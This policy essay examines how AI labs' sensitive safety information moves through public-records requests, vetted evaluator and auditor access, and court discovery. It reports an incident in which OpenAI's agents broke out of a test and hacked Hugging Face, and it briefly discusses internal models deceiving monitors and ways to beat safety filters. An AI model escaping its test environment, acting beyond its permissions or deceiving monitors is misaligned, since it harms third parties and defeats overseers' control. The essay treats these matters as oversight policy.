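Governments face a similar choice when they share information with each other. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) examines what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, should tell their counterparts in other countries. Under its framework, the institutes would consider whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security, and whether the information is proprietary.

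| Decision | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Detailed testing methods, test results shared after a model's release |
| Hold back from the wider group | Test results before release, reports of cyberattacks on labs, model weights |

The same test results move to a less restricted group once the model is public. Neither state's exemption for incident reports allows for such a change, because both exemptions are permanent. Thurnherr also worries about losing the labs' cooperation. An institute that depends on voluntary access may learn less next time if it shares a lab's secrets too widely, so a government that can compel answers can share more freely.

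Thurnherr's two questions would also give California's office more definite guidance than an instruction to "strongly consider" the risks. If a theft of model weights led to injuries, for instance, the office could tell the legislature which model was stolen and how many people were hurt, but leave out how the thief got in.

Dividing information well between the public and regulators doesn't ensure that what labs report is true. Charnock and colleagues concede that a lab could understate its internal risks and that a regulator reading the report would struggle to notice without access to the models. They think labs have little incentive to mislead because the reports create a written record that investigators can use later. That record may deter a lab that expects an investigation, but someone outside the lab still has to find the first discrepancy.

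## Competitors and data resellers using public records law

When an AI lab gives a document to a government body, the government's copy usually becomes a public record that anyone can request. California's SB 53 exempts the reports it requires from such requests, but governments hold many other documents from labs. For example, a federal agency that tests models may have a lab's description of its safeguards, and a city that buys a chatbot for its staff may have the lab's prices and its answers to a security questionnaire.

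The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets people request records from federal agencies without giving a reason, and most other freedom-of-information laws do the same. A rival lab therefore has the same right to request records as a reporter. The rule protects critics, because officials who could demand a reason could easily turn them away. Tests for vexatious requests don't catch the rival lab, because it may need only one short, polite request.

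### Who files the requests

*FOIA, Inc* (Kwoka, 2016) examined 2013 request logs from six federal agencies and found that businesses dominated at some of them, although Congress had expected journalists to be among FOIA's main users. The table lists shares from this research alongside what the businesses usually wanted.

| Agency | Commercial share of requests | What businesses often wanted |
|---|---|---|
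| Defense Logistics Agency | 96% | Summaries of bids for military contracts |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 79% | Pollution records for a property about to be sold |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 75% | Factory inspection forms |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 69% | Contracts attached to company filings, and investigation files |
| Federal Trade Commission | About a third | Over half of these requests came from law firms |

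Some of these businesses wanted information about competitors. Others were resellers, which request records in bulk and sell access to them. One charged $1,800 a year for a database of Defense Logistics Agency documents, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship.

The public paid nearly all the cost of answering commercial requests. *Inside FOIA, Inc* (Kwoka, 2016) reports that the FDA spent $33.6 million on records requests in fiscal 2013 and recovered $328,438 from commercial requesters. If a commercial request cost as much to answer as any other, their fees covered about 1.3% of the cost of their requests. More than 40% of commercial requests that year brought in no fee.

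The figures are old and don't describe the whole government. Kwoka (2022) later estimated that about 54% of all federal requests came from people seeking their own immigration files. But the FDA is a reasonable guide to what an AI regulator might face, because companies have to give it a lot of information that their rivals want.

Competitors don't yet seem to be making heavy use of federal records requests to learn about AI. Law Street Media's *Over 100 FOIA Requests to Federal Agencies* counted requests about AI during part of 2025 and found 36 from news media, 25 from nonprofits and only six from executives. Most of its examples concerned the government's own use of AI. But more than 25 requesters named no organization, and a careful competitor would also leave its name out.

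Resellers have grown much larger since Kwoka's study. SmartProcure and Pursuit each send about 180,000 requests a year, and NationGraph claims to send about 10,000 a day, according to Newsroom America. These companies use AI to turn the records into sales leads for businesses that want government customers. The town clerk of Panton, Vermont, which has 660 residents, said that answering their requests felt like doing unpaid opposition research.

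NationGraph claims to send 10,000 requests every weekday, which would come to 2.6 million a year. Federal agencies received a record 1.7 million requests from all requesters in fiscal 2025, so if the claim is right, most of NationGraph's requests must go to state and local offices. Those offices have fewer lawyers to notice that a contract file includes a lab's answers to security questions.

### What protects a company's information

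FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. For decades, when a company had to submit information, most courts treated it as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information.

The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps every year, and a grocery trade group fought the release. The court sided with the group 6–3, holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The court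 left open whether that assurance is necessary.

Suppose a law requires a lab to tell a federal agency how often a safety filter failed on a model it retired four years ago. Under the old test, anyone who wanted the figure withheld would have had to explain how a competitor could use it. Under *Argus Leader*, it may be enough that the lab usually keeps such figures private, so a lab that never discusses its failures makes its failure rates easier to withhold.

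A 2016 amendment to FOIA, however, lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. The amendment didn't apply in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper had made its request years earlier. Judges have since disagreed about how much harm an agency must show when the record is business information.

*Argus Leader* changed less for information that companies provide voluntarily, and US agencies have obtained much of their access to AI models this way. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington had already allowed the commission to withhold a nuclear industry group's safety reports. The group had supplied the reports voluntarily and didn't customarily release them to the public, and the judges wanted companies to keep cooperating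 with the government.

An exemption is little use to a company that doesn't know about the request. A 1987 executive order therefore requires agencies to notify a company before releasing information that the company properly marked as confidential, or whose release the agency thinks could cause the company substantial competitive harm. The company gets time to object. If the agency overrules the objection, it must explain why in writing and give the company some warning before the release date.

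The company can then sue. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to stop the release of workforce data it had filed as a military contractor. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions permit agencies to withhold records but don't require them to, so a company can't use FOIA to block a release. It can instead ask a judge to review the agency's decision under general administrative law. It usually argues that the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

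Such a suit can also be a delaying tactic. A lab that expects to lose might still sue if releasing an embarrassing test result six months later would do less damage.

### A rival asks for another lab's test results

Suppose a lab lets a federal testing body examine an unreleased model under an agreement that promises confidentiality. The testers get past the model's biology filter in 12 of 200 attempts and explain how in a report. A law firm then asks the body for all records of tests on the lab's models, without naming its client, a rival lab.

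The body has to process the request because FOIA doesn't require the firm to identify its client. It searches its files, finds the records and notifies the lab, which objects to releasing any of them. Officials then review the records.

| Record | What stops its release |
|---|---|
| The lab's description of its safeguards | Exemption 4 |
| An official's unfinished draft of the report | Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberation |
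| The passages explaining how the testers beat the filter | Exemption 4, if they reveal what the lab supplied |
| The failure rate, 12 in 200 | Possibly nothing |

The failure rate is the hardest item to withhold because Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from outside the government, and government testers produced this number themselves. Agencies can still withhold their own writing if it would reveal what a company told them. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA* (2023), the appeals court in Washington let the FAA withhold its comments on Boeing's 737 MAX where they would have revealed Boeing's confidential information. The lab would have to argue that the failure rate of 12 in 200 would similarly reveal confidential information about its filter.

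If the body decides to release the number, the lab can sue. The lab would probably lose if the judge agreed that no exemption applied, because FOIA would then require the release and the Trade Secrets Act wouldn't forbid it. The rival would learn that the filter failed 6% of the time, and so could everyone else. The figure would help the rival a little, but it is also what a safety researcher would most want to know.

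The rival could learn something even if the body had no records. Investors often ask the SEC whether it has investigated a company, and the agency's chief FOIA officer agreed with Kwoka that a "no records" reply can be as informative as a document. A reply that the testing body has no file on a lab's new model would similarly suggest that testing hadn't begun. Agencies can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, but only if its existence is exempt information.

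### Charging commercial users more

FOIA already has higher fees for businesses, which Congress created in 1986. One supporter, Senator Orrin Hatch, predicted that they could bring in up to $60 million, according to *A modest proposal for fee reform* (Blutstein, 2022). The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) shows that agencies collected $2.5 million in fees from all requesters in fiscal 2025, or 0.38% of what they spent on FOIA.

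Agencies have little reason to try harder to collect fees, since the money generally goes to the Treasury and not to the office that did the work. An agency that misses its deadline also usually cannot charge for searching.

Higher fees could still deter resellers. Federal agencies spent about $400 for each request they processed in 2025. At that price, Pursuit's 180,000 requests would cost $72 million a year, nearly three times the $25.5 million it has raised from investors. Requests to town clerks are probably cheaper to answer, but even a $50 fee per request would total $9 million a year.

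The same fee wouldn't stop a rival lab that wanted one document worth $10,000 to it. Fees reduce the burden of bulk requests, but they do little to protect secrets. They can also hurt reporters if officials apply them widely. In the federal survey by the FOIA Advisory Committee, some records staff wanted to charge the media too.

Some governments restrict commercial users in other ways. Indiana now lets agencies charge out-of-state requesters, serve residents first and refuse requests they suspect are data scraping. Adams County, Indiana, has banned commercial use of its records. Transparency advocates worry that rules like these will also hinder journalists, researchers and immigration lawyers, according to Newsroom America.

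A ban on resale is easiest to enforce against companies that advertise what they sell. CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026) reports that New Mexico reprimanded Metric Media, a network of partisan news sites, for selling voter data it had obtained through records requests. But nobody would notice if engineers at a rival lab read a released document and quietly changed their own training method.

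### Publishing what one requester gets

Under a policy called "release to one, release to all", an agency that gives a record to one person also posts it online. A reseller can then charge only for organizing the records and making them searchable. The Justice Department tested the policy at seven agencies in 2015, but the government never completed a general rule. Some reporters objected that they would lose scoops if competitors got the documents at the same time. Waiting a week or two before posting would mostly address this objection.

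A rival lab still benefits from learning how another lab's safeguard works if the agency posts the released document online. Posting also makes mistakes worse. If an official accidentally releases a filter's weak point to one law firm, the lab might persuade the firm to return the document, but it can't recall a web page that attackers have copied. An agency should therefore check a safety document again for dangerous details before posting it.

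Publishing request logs could help labs find out who has been asking about them. In its *Statutory Reform Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), the FOIA Advisory Committee recommends that Congress require agencies to publish these logs regularly. The logs would include most requesters' names, any organization they mention and the fees they paid. A rival could still conceal its identity by filing through a law firm. The logs can also reveal a reporter's investigation to the company being investigated. The firm behind the AI count in Law Street Media already sells request tracking as competitive intelligence.

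### Publishing before anyone asks

Kwoka argues that limiting commercial requests won't solve the problem, and that agencies should instead publish the kinds of records businesses routinely request. About 80% of the EPA's requests had been for records about a particular property. The agency built an online tool, MyProperty, that lets anyone search by address and get the same result as a FOIA request. This saves staff time and gives tenants access to information that property developers would otherwise have paid consultants to find.

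Publishing records before anyone requests them works less well when staff must check each one for secrets. The FDA issues 10,000 to 12,000 factory inspection forms a year, and people request only 25% to 35% of them. The agency released 93% of the requested forms in full, but staff had to read them all to find the other 7%. If the FDA issues 11,000 forms and people request 30%, staff review 3,300. Publishing all 11,000 would more than triple the work.

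An AI testing body could avoid this by writing each report in two parts. The public part could give the model's name, the dangers the body tested for, the overall results and whether the lab fixed the problems. A separate file could hold the lab's own documents and the methods that beat its safeguards. Staff would publish the public part when the model came out and carefully review the separate file only if someone requested it.

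Confidential records could also become public automatically after a set period. The SEC lets companies keep some contracts confidential for a fixed period, typically ten years, and some requesters ask for them as soon as it ends. Officials once considered posting the contracts at that point but lacked the resources. An AI agency could use a shorter period for a retired model's test results and extend it if a current model shares a weakness they reveal.

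Agencies must already publish records that people have requested three or more times, but Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation told CJR that they often don't.

### The case that secrecy is the bigger problem

Press-freedom groups see delay and excessive withholding as FOIA's main failures, and federal figures strongly support this view. The Department of Justice counted 339,671 overdue requests at the end of fiscal 2025, 27% more than a year earlier. Full-time staff fell by 14%, and the backlog of appeals more than doubled to 11,652. Officials released records in full for 19% of the requests they reviewed for exemptions.

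Adam Marshall writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's series on free expression that many reporters now use FOIA only for projects with distant deadlines, such as books. According to Harper, litigation separates the requests that agencies process from those they don't. A rival lab can afford a lawsuit more easily than a freelance reporter can, so a slow system may favor the strategic requester.

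Commercial requests can't explain most of the federal backlog. The Department of Homeland Security received 60% of all requests in 2025 and had half of the overdue ones. Most requests to its immigration agencies come from people seeking their own files. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tackling the Root Causes of Delays for Government Information*, Michele Kimball blames delays on a shortage of money, staff and technology. At an agency like the FDA, though, businesses file most of the requests, and serving them another way would free staff to handle the rest.

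Exemption 4 made up only 0.68% of the exemptions that agencies cited in 2025, far less than personal privacy. Immigration files dominate the total and seldom contain business secrets, so the low share doesn't show that agencies rarely overuse the exemption. The share would be much higher at a body whose files are mostly lab submissions.

Exempting everything in those files would stop rivals with little effort from the agency, but it would also prevent anyone from finding out whether the agency had missed a danger or treated one lab more leniently than another.

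### The framework nobody outside could read

Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the US administration's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models shows how this can happen. In September 2026 the government produced 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The nonprofit then narrowed its request to a few kinds of record, including the framework itself.

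On October 30 the government told the group that it was withholding every page it had found, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports. The refusal became public in early November. The government listed 30 records, with a total of 60 pages:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation or legal advice |
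| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal advice |
| 28 messages to labs about "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The business-information claim for the 28 messages is plausible. The government explained that it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists, and a rival could use such a list to approach another lab's customers. *Top 2024 court decisions* (Blutstein and Mulvey, 2025) describes a 2024 case in which a federal judge found that the names of companies supplying an execution drug counted as commercial information.

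That reasoning doesn't cover the framework, because the government wrote it and didn't cite the business exemption for it. Participating labs presumably have to know the terms, so the secrecy mainly hides them from the public and from companies outside the program. New labs can't read the rules to prepare for a review. Outsiders also can't check whether officials apply the same rules to companies the White House likes and companies it doesn't, which is part of why Protect Democracy sued.

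Some of the framework may deserve protection. If it lists the hacking abilities that trigger a review, a foreign intelligence service could learn what the government fears most. But any pages that explain how long a review takes or how a lab can dispute the result seem unlikely to be dangerous. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material, and the government maintained that nothing in the seven pages could be separated. Such full denials are unusual; in 2025, agencies issued them for about 6% of the requests they reviewed for exemptions.

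Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims. A judge can read the documents privately and order parts of them released, which would test the claims without giving anything to a rival or an attacker. That requires a plaintiff with lawyers, and it may take longer than the framework stays in use.

Legislators could prevent the same dispute at a future AI regulator by exempting labs' submissions from public records requests for a limited time, while requiring the regulator to publish its own rules, its legal authority and the names of the labs it reviews. This information would give a rival little it could use against another lab. If the regulator had a real security concern, it could redact specific passages and show them to a judge or an inspector general.

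## Giving vetted evaluators and auditors deeper access

A lab that shares its own files can vet a few outsiders and show them far more than it could safely publish. An agency has less choice under public records law, because if it releases a document to a safety researcher, it usually has to release it to a rival lab too.

How much a lab should show a reader depends on the risk that the reader will misuse the material. Suppose a lab has three files about a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions. The last column of the table gives the cutoff from the earlier formula, $B/(B+H)$.

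| File | Benefit if the reader is honest | Harm if not | Highest acceptable chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of what the filter does | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Its failure rate in each language | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| The filter itself | 20 | 20,000 | 0.1% |

An anonymous requester with a 5% chance of misusing the material should get only the summary. If a background check lowers that chance to 0.5%, the lab is justified in sharing the failure rates too. The lab could let someone use the filter itself if they worked on the lab's premises under supervision and the chance of misuse fell below 0.1%.

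### Going through the gate at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI named four organizations whose staff would assess its safety work from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms show what an outsider has to accept at each step.

1. **Applying.** Transluce negotiated a six-week pilot to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
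2. **Vetting.** OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and desks.
3. **Seeing.** The team can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI runs only internally, and read their raw chains of thought (the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers). It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides.
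4. **Publishing.** Transluce writes the report. OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models at all.
5. **Disputing.** Disagreements go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the full findings.

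The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious of these limits. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its monitors, it couldn't tell the public. The best term gives Transluce the right to report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. This makes refusals visible without exposing OpenAI's secrets.

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's pilot falls far short of that, and Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that the company didn't have to admit them.

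### What each level of access reveals

Labs and evaluators need a common way to describe how much access an evaluator had. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The paper sorts information into minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. The middle column below lists the information about safeguards that the paper includes at each level, and the last column describes what an attacker could do with a leaked copy.

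| Disclosure | What evaluators learn about safeguards | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Which safeguards exist, and what kinds of incidents and weaknesses the lab tracks | Choosing where to start |
| Substantial | How the filters work, the scores at which they block a message and how well they perform | Writing messages that score just below the cutoff |
| Comprehensive | The filters themselves, the attack prompts used in safety training and the rules on staff access | Rehearsing an attack until it works |

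The paper combines the three kinds of access into levels. Access Level 1 lets evaluators question the model, read its reasoning, switch off its filters and try a version without refusal training. Level 2 lets them train the model further on their own data and see the probability it assigned to each word it might have written. At Level 3, they can inspect and alter the model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues suggest Level 1 for minor updates and Level 2 for large jumps in ability. Level 3 might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

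Even Level 1 includes details of how the filters work and perform, which the paper elsewhere classes as substantial disclosure. Evaluators need these details because, under the EU's code of practice, they are expected to judge whether safeguards are effective, which they couldn't do from a list alone.

Deeper access lets evaluators find dangers that questioning a model can miss, such as a hidden behavior that only an unusual phrase triggers. It also creates new ways for information to leak. Word probabilities, for instance, can help someone work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several labs might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage most of this risk with methods from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, records of every file opened and nondisclosure agreements. A lab can also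 run the model on its own servers so that evaluators never hold a copy. Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 within reach for leading labs now.

Evaluators can be as short of time as they are of access. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week in 2025, which is too little time to make much use of a thousand pages of disclosure.

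### From testing a model to auditing a company

Evaluators test what a model can do. Auditors also check whether the company does what it says, so they need internal records and interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company.

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly speaks about one system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all leading developers.
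- AAL-2 adds more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a view of risks across the whole company. The paper wants the most advanced labs to reach it soon.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take progressively less for granted, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is feasible yet.

The paper suggests letting only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive files, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could summarize or analyze files too sensitive for any auditor to read, though the auditor would then depend on that system's accuracy. The company's board and executives, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. Findings would expire when the facts behind them change, because a new model version can make an earlier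 audit wrong.

Brundage and colleagues also propose legal safe harbors for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith, provided that auditors follow established best practices. The protection should not leave a "liability gap", in which nobody answers for harm. Requiring best practices is sensible because unconditional protection would also cover an auditor who approved a system without examining it. A regulator could similarly reduce a lab's penalty for a fault its auditor found, if the lab had given the auditor full access and fixed the fault promptly. Reducing the penalty merely because the lab hired an auditor would reward labs for hiring a lenient one.

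Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from more audits. The paper's comparison with financial auditing is still fair, because companies routinely show accountants and potential buyers files they would never publish.

### A legal right to apply: Article 40

The EU already has a vetting process that companies don't control. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets researchers seek non-public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them and sends the request to the company.

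Researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must show that they can keep the data secure, and that they need it to study systemic risks in the EU or what platforms do about them. They must also publish their results free of charge.

A platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a data request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the researcher's need, and the regulator decides. This is a good rule for AI labs. For example, a lab that didn't want to hand over a filter's cutoff scores couldn't simply refuse, but it could offer to let the researcher test messages against the filter on the lab's computers.

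The law passed in 2022, but researchers couldn't apply for non-public data until October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Platforms have resisted even Article 40's simpler provision on data that are already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. An AI law that copied Article 40 would need penalties from the start, and much shorter deadlines because a lab may replace a model within months.

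### When the lab chooses its examiner

Most outside access to AI labs still depends on the lab's consent, so a lab can shop for a lenient auditor. Suppose three auditors would each independently notice a serious flaw 70% of the time. If the lab hires all three privately and publishes only the most favorable report, the chance that at least one missed the flaw is $1-0.7^3$, or about 66%. A single auditor named in advance would miss it 30% of the time. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms to prevent such shopping, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors.

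Refusing payment removes only part of the problem, as METR's work shows. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes how two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher examined the incident at OpenAI's offices. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

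OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13 and excluded earlier incidents, its own investigation and its planned fixes. It could also redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR says it marked every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

The arrangement also had strengths. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, the second time with a fuller set of records after they pointed out gaps. They saw more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. This was much better than METR's early work with labs, which *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes as informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found.

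METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with labs, and that not wanting to discourage them from inviting investigators in future affected its judgment while drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions. But an evaluator that depends on labs for access has a reason to be gentle with them, even if it never takes their money.

In a letter to Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) raised the limits, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms and provided data from a single week. He adds that other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal wants mandatory independent audits. METR itself has asked for independent researchers to conduct, or at least review, investigations of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR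 urges independent root cause investigations*.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An evaluator also depends on employees who will answer its questions. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

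OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It later described a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) adds that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons or link the firings to METR.

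Each of the three gave a different account:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. The researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

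The letter also denies that they leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. It expresses fear that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing the messages and the rules that governed them. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have sent METR something that OpenAI's rules didn't allow. OpenAI could also have used a minor breach to remove people it found inconvenient. METR was among the assessors OpenAI named in November, so the fear that the two would stop working together has not come true. The fear of tighter limits is harder to judge, because the pilot offers more in some respects than METR had, but less than Altman promised.

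Employees who think they could be fired for giving an evaluator a helpful answer will give fewer helpful answers. A lab can reduce that risk by writing down what its staff may tell an evaluator and letting both sides keep a log of what they share. If the lab suspects a breach, someone outside the managers' chain of command should read the log before the lab fires anyone. The log would also protect the lab, since it could prove a real leak.

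### Who should guard the gate

A gatekeeper tends to avoid the error it will be blamed for. No study has compared gatekeepers for AI labs, so the table is a prediction based on the gatekeepers' incentives.

| Gatekeeper | Likely error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | Wrongful refusal, especially of critics | A leak or a harsh report hurts the lab more than a refusal does |
| A regulator | Wrongful refusal through delay | Officials get more blame for a leak than for a slow answer |
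| An independent body that charges applicants | Harmful release | It earns more by approving more people |
| An independent body run by existing evaluators | Wrongful refusal of newcomers | New evaluators compete with its members |

Dividing the job among an independent body, the lab and a regulator would work better than giving it all to one of them. The independent body could accredit evaluators by checking their competence, finances and security once, so that each lab didn't have to. The lab would choose a secure way to show the files and could object to sharing a particular detail, and the regulator would rule on the objection within a fixed time. The accrediting body would also need a supervisor, and Brundage and colleagues suggest one modeled on the US board that oversees companies' financial auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

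Without such a law, the lab's own board must settle disputes. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a better judge than the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but its members still sit on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The evaluator's freedom to publish a list of the requests the lab refused therefore matters most where no regulator can overrule the lab.

### Newcomers and critics

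Vetting favors people the gatekeeper already knows. A well-funded institute has a security officer, a lawyer and a record of past evaluations, while a graduate student with a better idea may have none of these. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires researchers to be affiliated with a research organization to access non-public data, which excludes most freelance journalists. A lab may also find it easier to reject a critic as a security risk than to admit that it dislikes the criticism.

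Defenders of vetting can answer that a leak does the same damage whoever causes it, and that files are easier to steal from a student's laptop than from a locked room. That is a better argument for controlling where people read sensitive files than for excluding the student, who could use the same room or a controlled interface on the lab's servers. Labs or public funders could pay for the travel and equipment.

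Graded access also gives newcomers a way to start. In the biology example, a student with a 0.5% chance of misusing the material could see the failure rates but not the filter, and could earn deeper access by handling that information well. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation, and would let small specialists join larger auditors as subcontractors. This helps people with rare skills, but not a critic whom the larger auditor is afraid to bring along.

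Some critics will lack inside access under any system, and they can find things that invited evaluators don't. The people who found the agents' posts on the German website were working from public material, outside the limits OpenAI had set for METR. Deeper access for a few should therefore supplement, not replace, public reports and legal protection for uninvited researchers.

A gatekeeper can also define conflicts of interest narrowly, which makes it harder to exclude critics. It should ask applicants about money, jobs, investments and pending lawsuits, but not about what they have written about the lab. If a lab can treat published criticism as a conflict, it will end up with examiners who have never found fault with it.

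## How courts control the use of documents obtained in lawsuits

A lab can turn away an evaluator it distrusts, but if a direct competitor sues it and the case reaches discovery, the lab may have to show that competitor its secrets. US courts have supervised such disclosures for decades, using controls designed for hostile recipients.

Suppose a lab advertises that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous biology questions. A rival sues, claiming that the advertisement is false and that it lost customers as a result. The rival asks for every document about safety tests on any of the lab's models since 2022.

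### Making and answering the request

The federal rule quoted in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) lets parties obtain documents only if they are relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. To decide what is proportional, judges weigh the money and issues at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the likely benefit justifies the cost.

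Tests of a coding model aren't relevant to an advertisement about biology. The full request is also out of proportion. If it covers 400,000 documents and reviewers read 50 an hour, the review would take 8,000 hours. Limiting the request to tests of the advertised filter might leave 6,000 documents, which would take 120 hours.

The rival's lawyer must sign the request, certifying that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe it isn't meant to harass, cause delay or run up costs, and isn't unreasonably burdensome. A judge must punish a false certification unless the lawyer had a substantial justification. A lawyer who expects to face the same judge again may be more careful than the client would be. But in *Mancia v. Mayflower* (2008), a federal judge complained that few lawyers seemed to understand or follow this rule.

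The lab normally has 30 days to respond. It must give specific reasons for each objection (calling the request "overly broad" isn't enough), say whether it is withholding anything, and hand over whatever it doesn't dispute. The two sides must try to compromise before either can ask a judge to decide, and here they agree on the 6,000 documents.

### Reading the documents

The lab and the rival then negotiate a protective order, and the judge signs it. The order limits who may see the documents and what they may do with them. If the two sides can't agree, the judge can impose an order for good cause.

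| Document | Who can read it for the rival | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A test summary the lab gave customers | Anyone | None |
| The filter's failure rate in each language | Outside lawyers and approved experts | They can't share it with the rival's staff |
| The filter's code and the prompts that beat it | The same people | They read it on an isolated computer |
| Tests of unrelated models | Nobody | The lab keeps them |

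The lawyers-only tier in the second row excludes the rival's engineers and executives, and usually any staff lawyer who helps make competitive decisions. The rival must name its experts in advance, and the lab can object to one who also designs filters for the rival. The drawback is that the rival's lawyers may have to advise it on whether to settle without telling it everything they know.

The federal court that covers Silicon Valley publishes a model order for protecting source code in lawsuits. Reviewers read the code on a secured computer with no internet connection. They can't copy it to their own devices, and they can request paper copies only of the limited parts they need. A lab could seek the same treatment for prompts that get past its filter, since those prompts would help an attacker more than most code would.

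### Preventing and punishing misuse

Readers may use the files only in the lawsuit and must return or destroy them soon after it ends. They will still remember what they read, so judges in patent cases sometimes add a restriction. A lawyer who reads a competitor's technical secrets may have to stop drafting patents in that field for a period such as two years. A similar bar could keep the rival's expert from designing biology filters, but few people have the right expertise, and some would refuse the job on those terms.

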